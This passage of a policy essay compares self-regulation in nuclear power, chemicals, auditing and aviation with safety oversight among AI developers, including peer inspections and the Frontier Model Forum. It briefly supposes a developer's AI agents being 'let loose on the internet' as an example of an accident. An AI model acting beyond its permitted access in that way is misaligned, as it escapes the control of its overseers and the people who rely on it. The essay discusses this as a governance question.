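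On paper, Boeing's safety management system followed the international and FAA models. But the experts found that its procedures didn't ensure that all employees understood their part in it. The procedures and training were complicated and kept changing, which confused people, especially across different sites. Employees had trouble explaining the company's safety measurements, and senior managers had a higher opinion of the safety culture than their staff did. AI developers could have the same problem. Each revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may have been sensible, but an engineer who learned an early version could easily be wrong about what the policy now requires.

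The experts thought Boeing had made its certifying employees more independent by reorganising their unit so that their ordinary managers had fewer opportunities to interfere. Managers could still retaliate, however, because they could influence pay and decide who would lose their jobs first in a downturn. Some of the employees doubted that they could report a problem safely. Reviewers at AI developers are in a similar position if the head of a product has a say in their bonuses.

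The panel's evidence shows what employees knew and feared more clearly than how well they certified aircraft. The accident record is also hard to interpret. US airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash, and manufacturers' employees certified aircraft for the FAA throughout that time. But pilot training, air traffic control and near-miss reporting also contributed to that record, which excludes the two 737 MAX crashes because both aircraft belonged to foreign airlines. The FAA can, however, take back the powers it delegates. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and it returned part of that job only in 2025.

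### Five conditions compared

Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes three features that King thinks the more effective programmes share: someone outside the industry can put pressure on members, an impartial party checks compliance, and members have a forum for revising the rules. The four industries suggest a slightly longer list.

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Auditing | Aviation | AI developers |
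|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate after an accident | Strong | Strong for reputation, weaker for cost | Weak, since competitors gain the clients | Partial | Growing, but competitors may gain customers |
| Agreed measures of safety | Radiation exposure, emergency shutdowns | Accidents, reported emissions | Accounting and auditing standards | Detailed design rules | Few, and often disputed |
| Peer access | Regular inspections by other utilities' staff | Meetings, then voluntary peer reviews from 1996 | Peer reviews until 2002, now public inspectors | Company employees acting for the FAA | Occasional tests of one another's models |
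| Sanction | Grades, insurance premiums, shutdown | Expulsion, unused in the early years | Fines and bans | Grounding, loss of delegated powers | State fines and lawsuits |
| Regulator in reserve | NRC | Environmental and workplace agencies, with gaps | Oversight board and SEC | FAA | European Commission, several US states |

None of these industries is a close match for AI. Nuclear utilities mostly sold electricity in their own areas, so an inspector visiting from another utility could do little harm with what he learned. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn something worth a great deal of money. Chemical companies had an official inventory of toxic releases, but nobody keeps a comparable public record of dangerous behaviour by AI models. Auditors examine other companies' accounts, so their conflicts of interest come mainly from their clients rather than from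 products of their own. Aircraft designs change slowly and a regulator must approve them before anyone can sell them, whereas a developer in the United States doesn't need a licence to release a model.

Still, AI developers are arguably acquiring some of the conditions that helped the nuclear industry, and the events of 2026 have strengthened that case. Anthropic began the review that uncovered its own incidents just after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The disclosure apparently prompted the review, which is how INPO wants its members to respond to each other's accidents. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* quotes Chris Jahn, the council's head, as saying that each incident at a chemical company, whether or not it is a member, "gives us a black eye". AI executives may come to see incidents at other developers the same way.

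AI developers may also decide that a competitor's accident is good for business. A company whose supplier has let its agents loose on the internet can switch to another developer within days, whereas a household can't easily choose a different nuclear plant. Whether an accident helps or hurts other developers probably depends on its size, since a small one sends them customers and a large one could lead governments to restrict everybody.

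Regulators in Europe and several American states have also become more of a threat to AI developers. None of them has the NRC's technical staff or its power to shut down an unsafe plant based on a colleague's inspection report. California's fines are unlikely to worry a large developer as much as losing insurance would worry a utility.

AI developers have done least to let their peers inspect them. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic made a useful start by running some of their safety tests on each other's public models and publishing the results, but neither inspected the other's offices, training runs or internal decisions. Several developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 to share research and good practice. Unlike INPO, it has no power to grade its members. If it gained that power while also representing the industry in politics, it would face the same objection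 that the oil spill commission made to the American Petroleum Institute.

Paying for inspections would be easier than agreeing on what the inspectors should measure and stopping them from taking secrets back with them. If six large developers each agreed to an inspection every six months by a team of 20 people for six weeks, the twelve inspections would take 1,440 weeks of work a year, or about 30 full-time people, a small fraction of INPO's staff of 400. The developers could begin with matters that involve few secrets, such as whether the on-call staff know when to stop a run. INPO's inspectors could watch operators in a simulator, and a visiting team could watch engineers respond to a realistic alert without seeing how the company trains its models.
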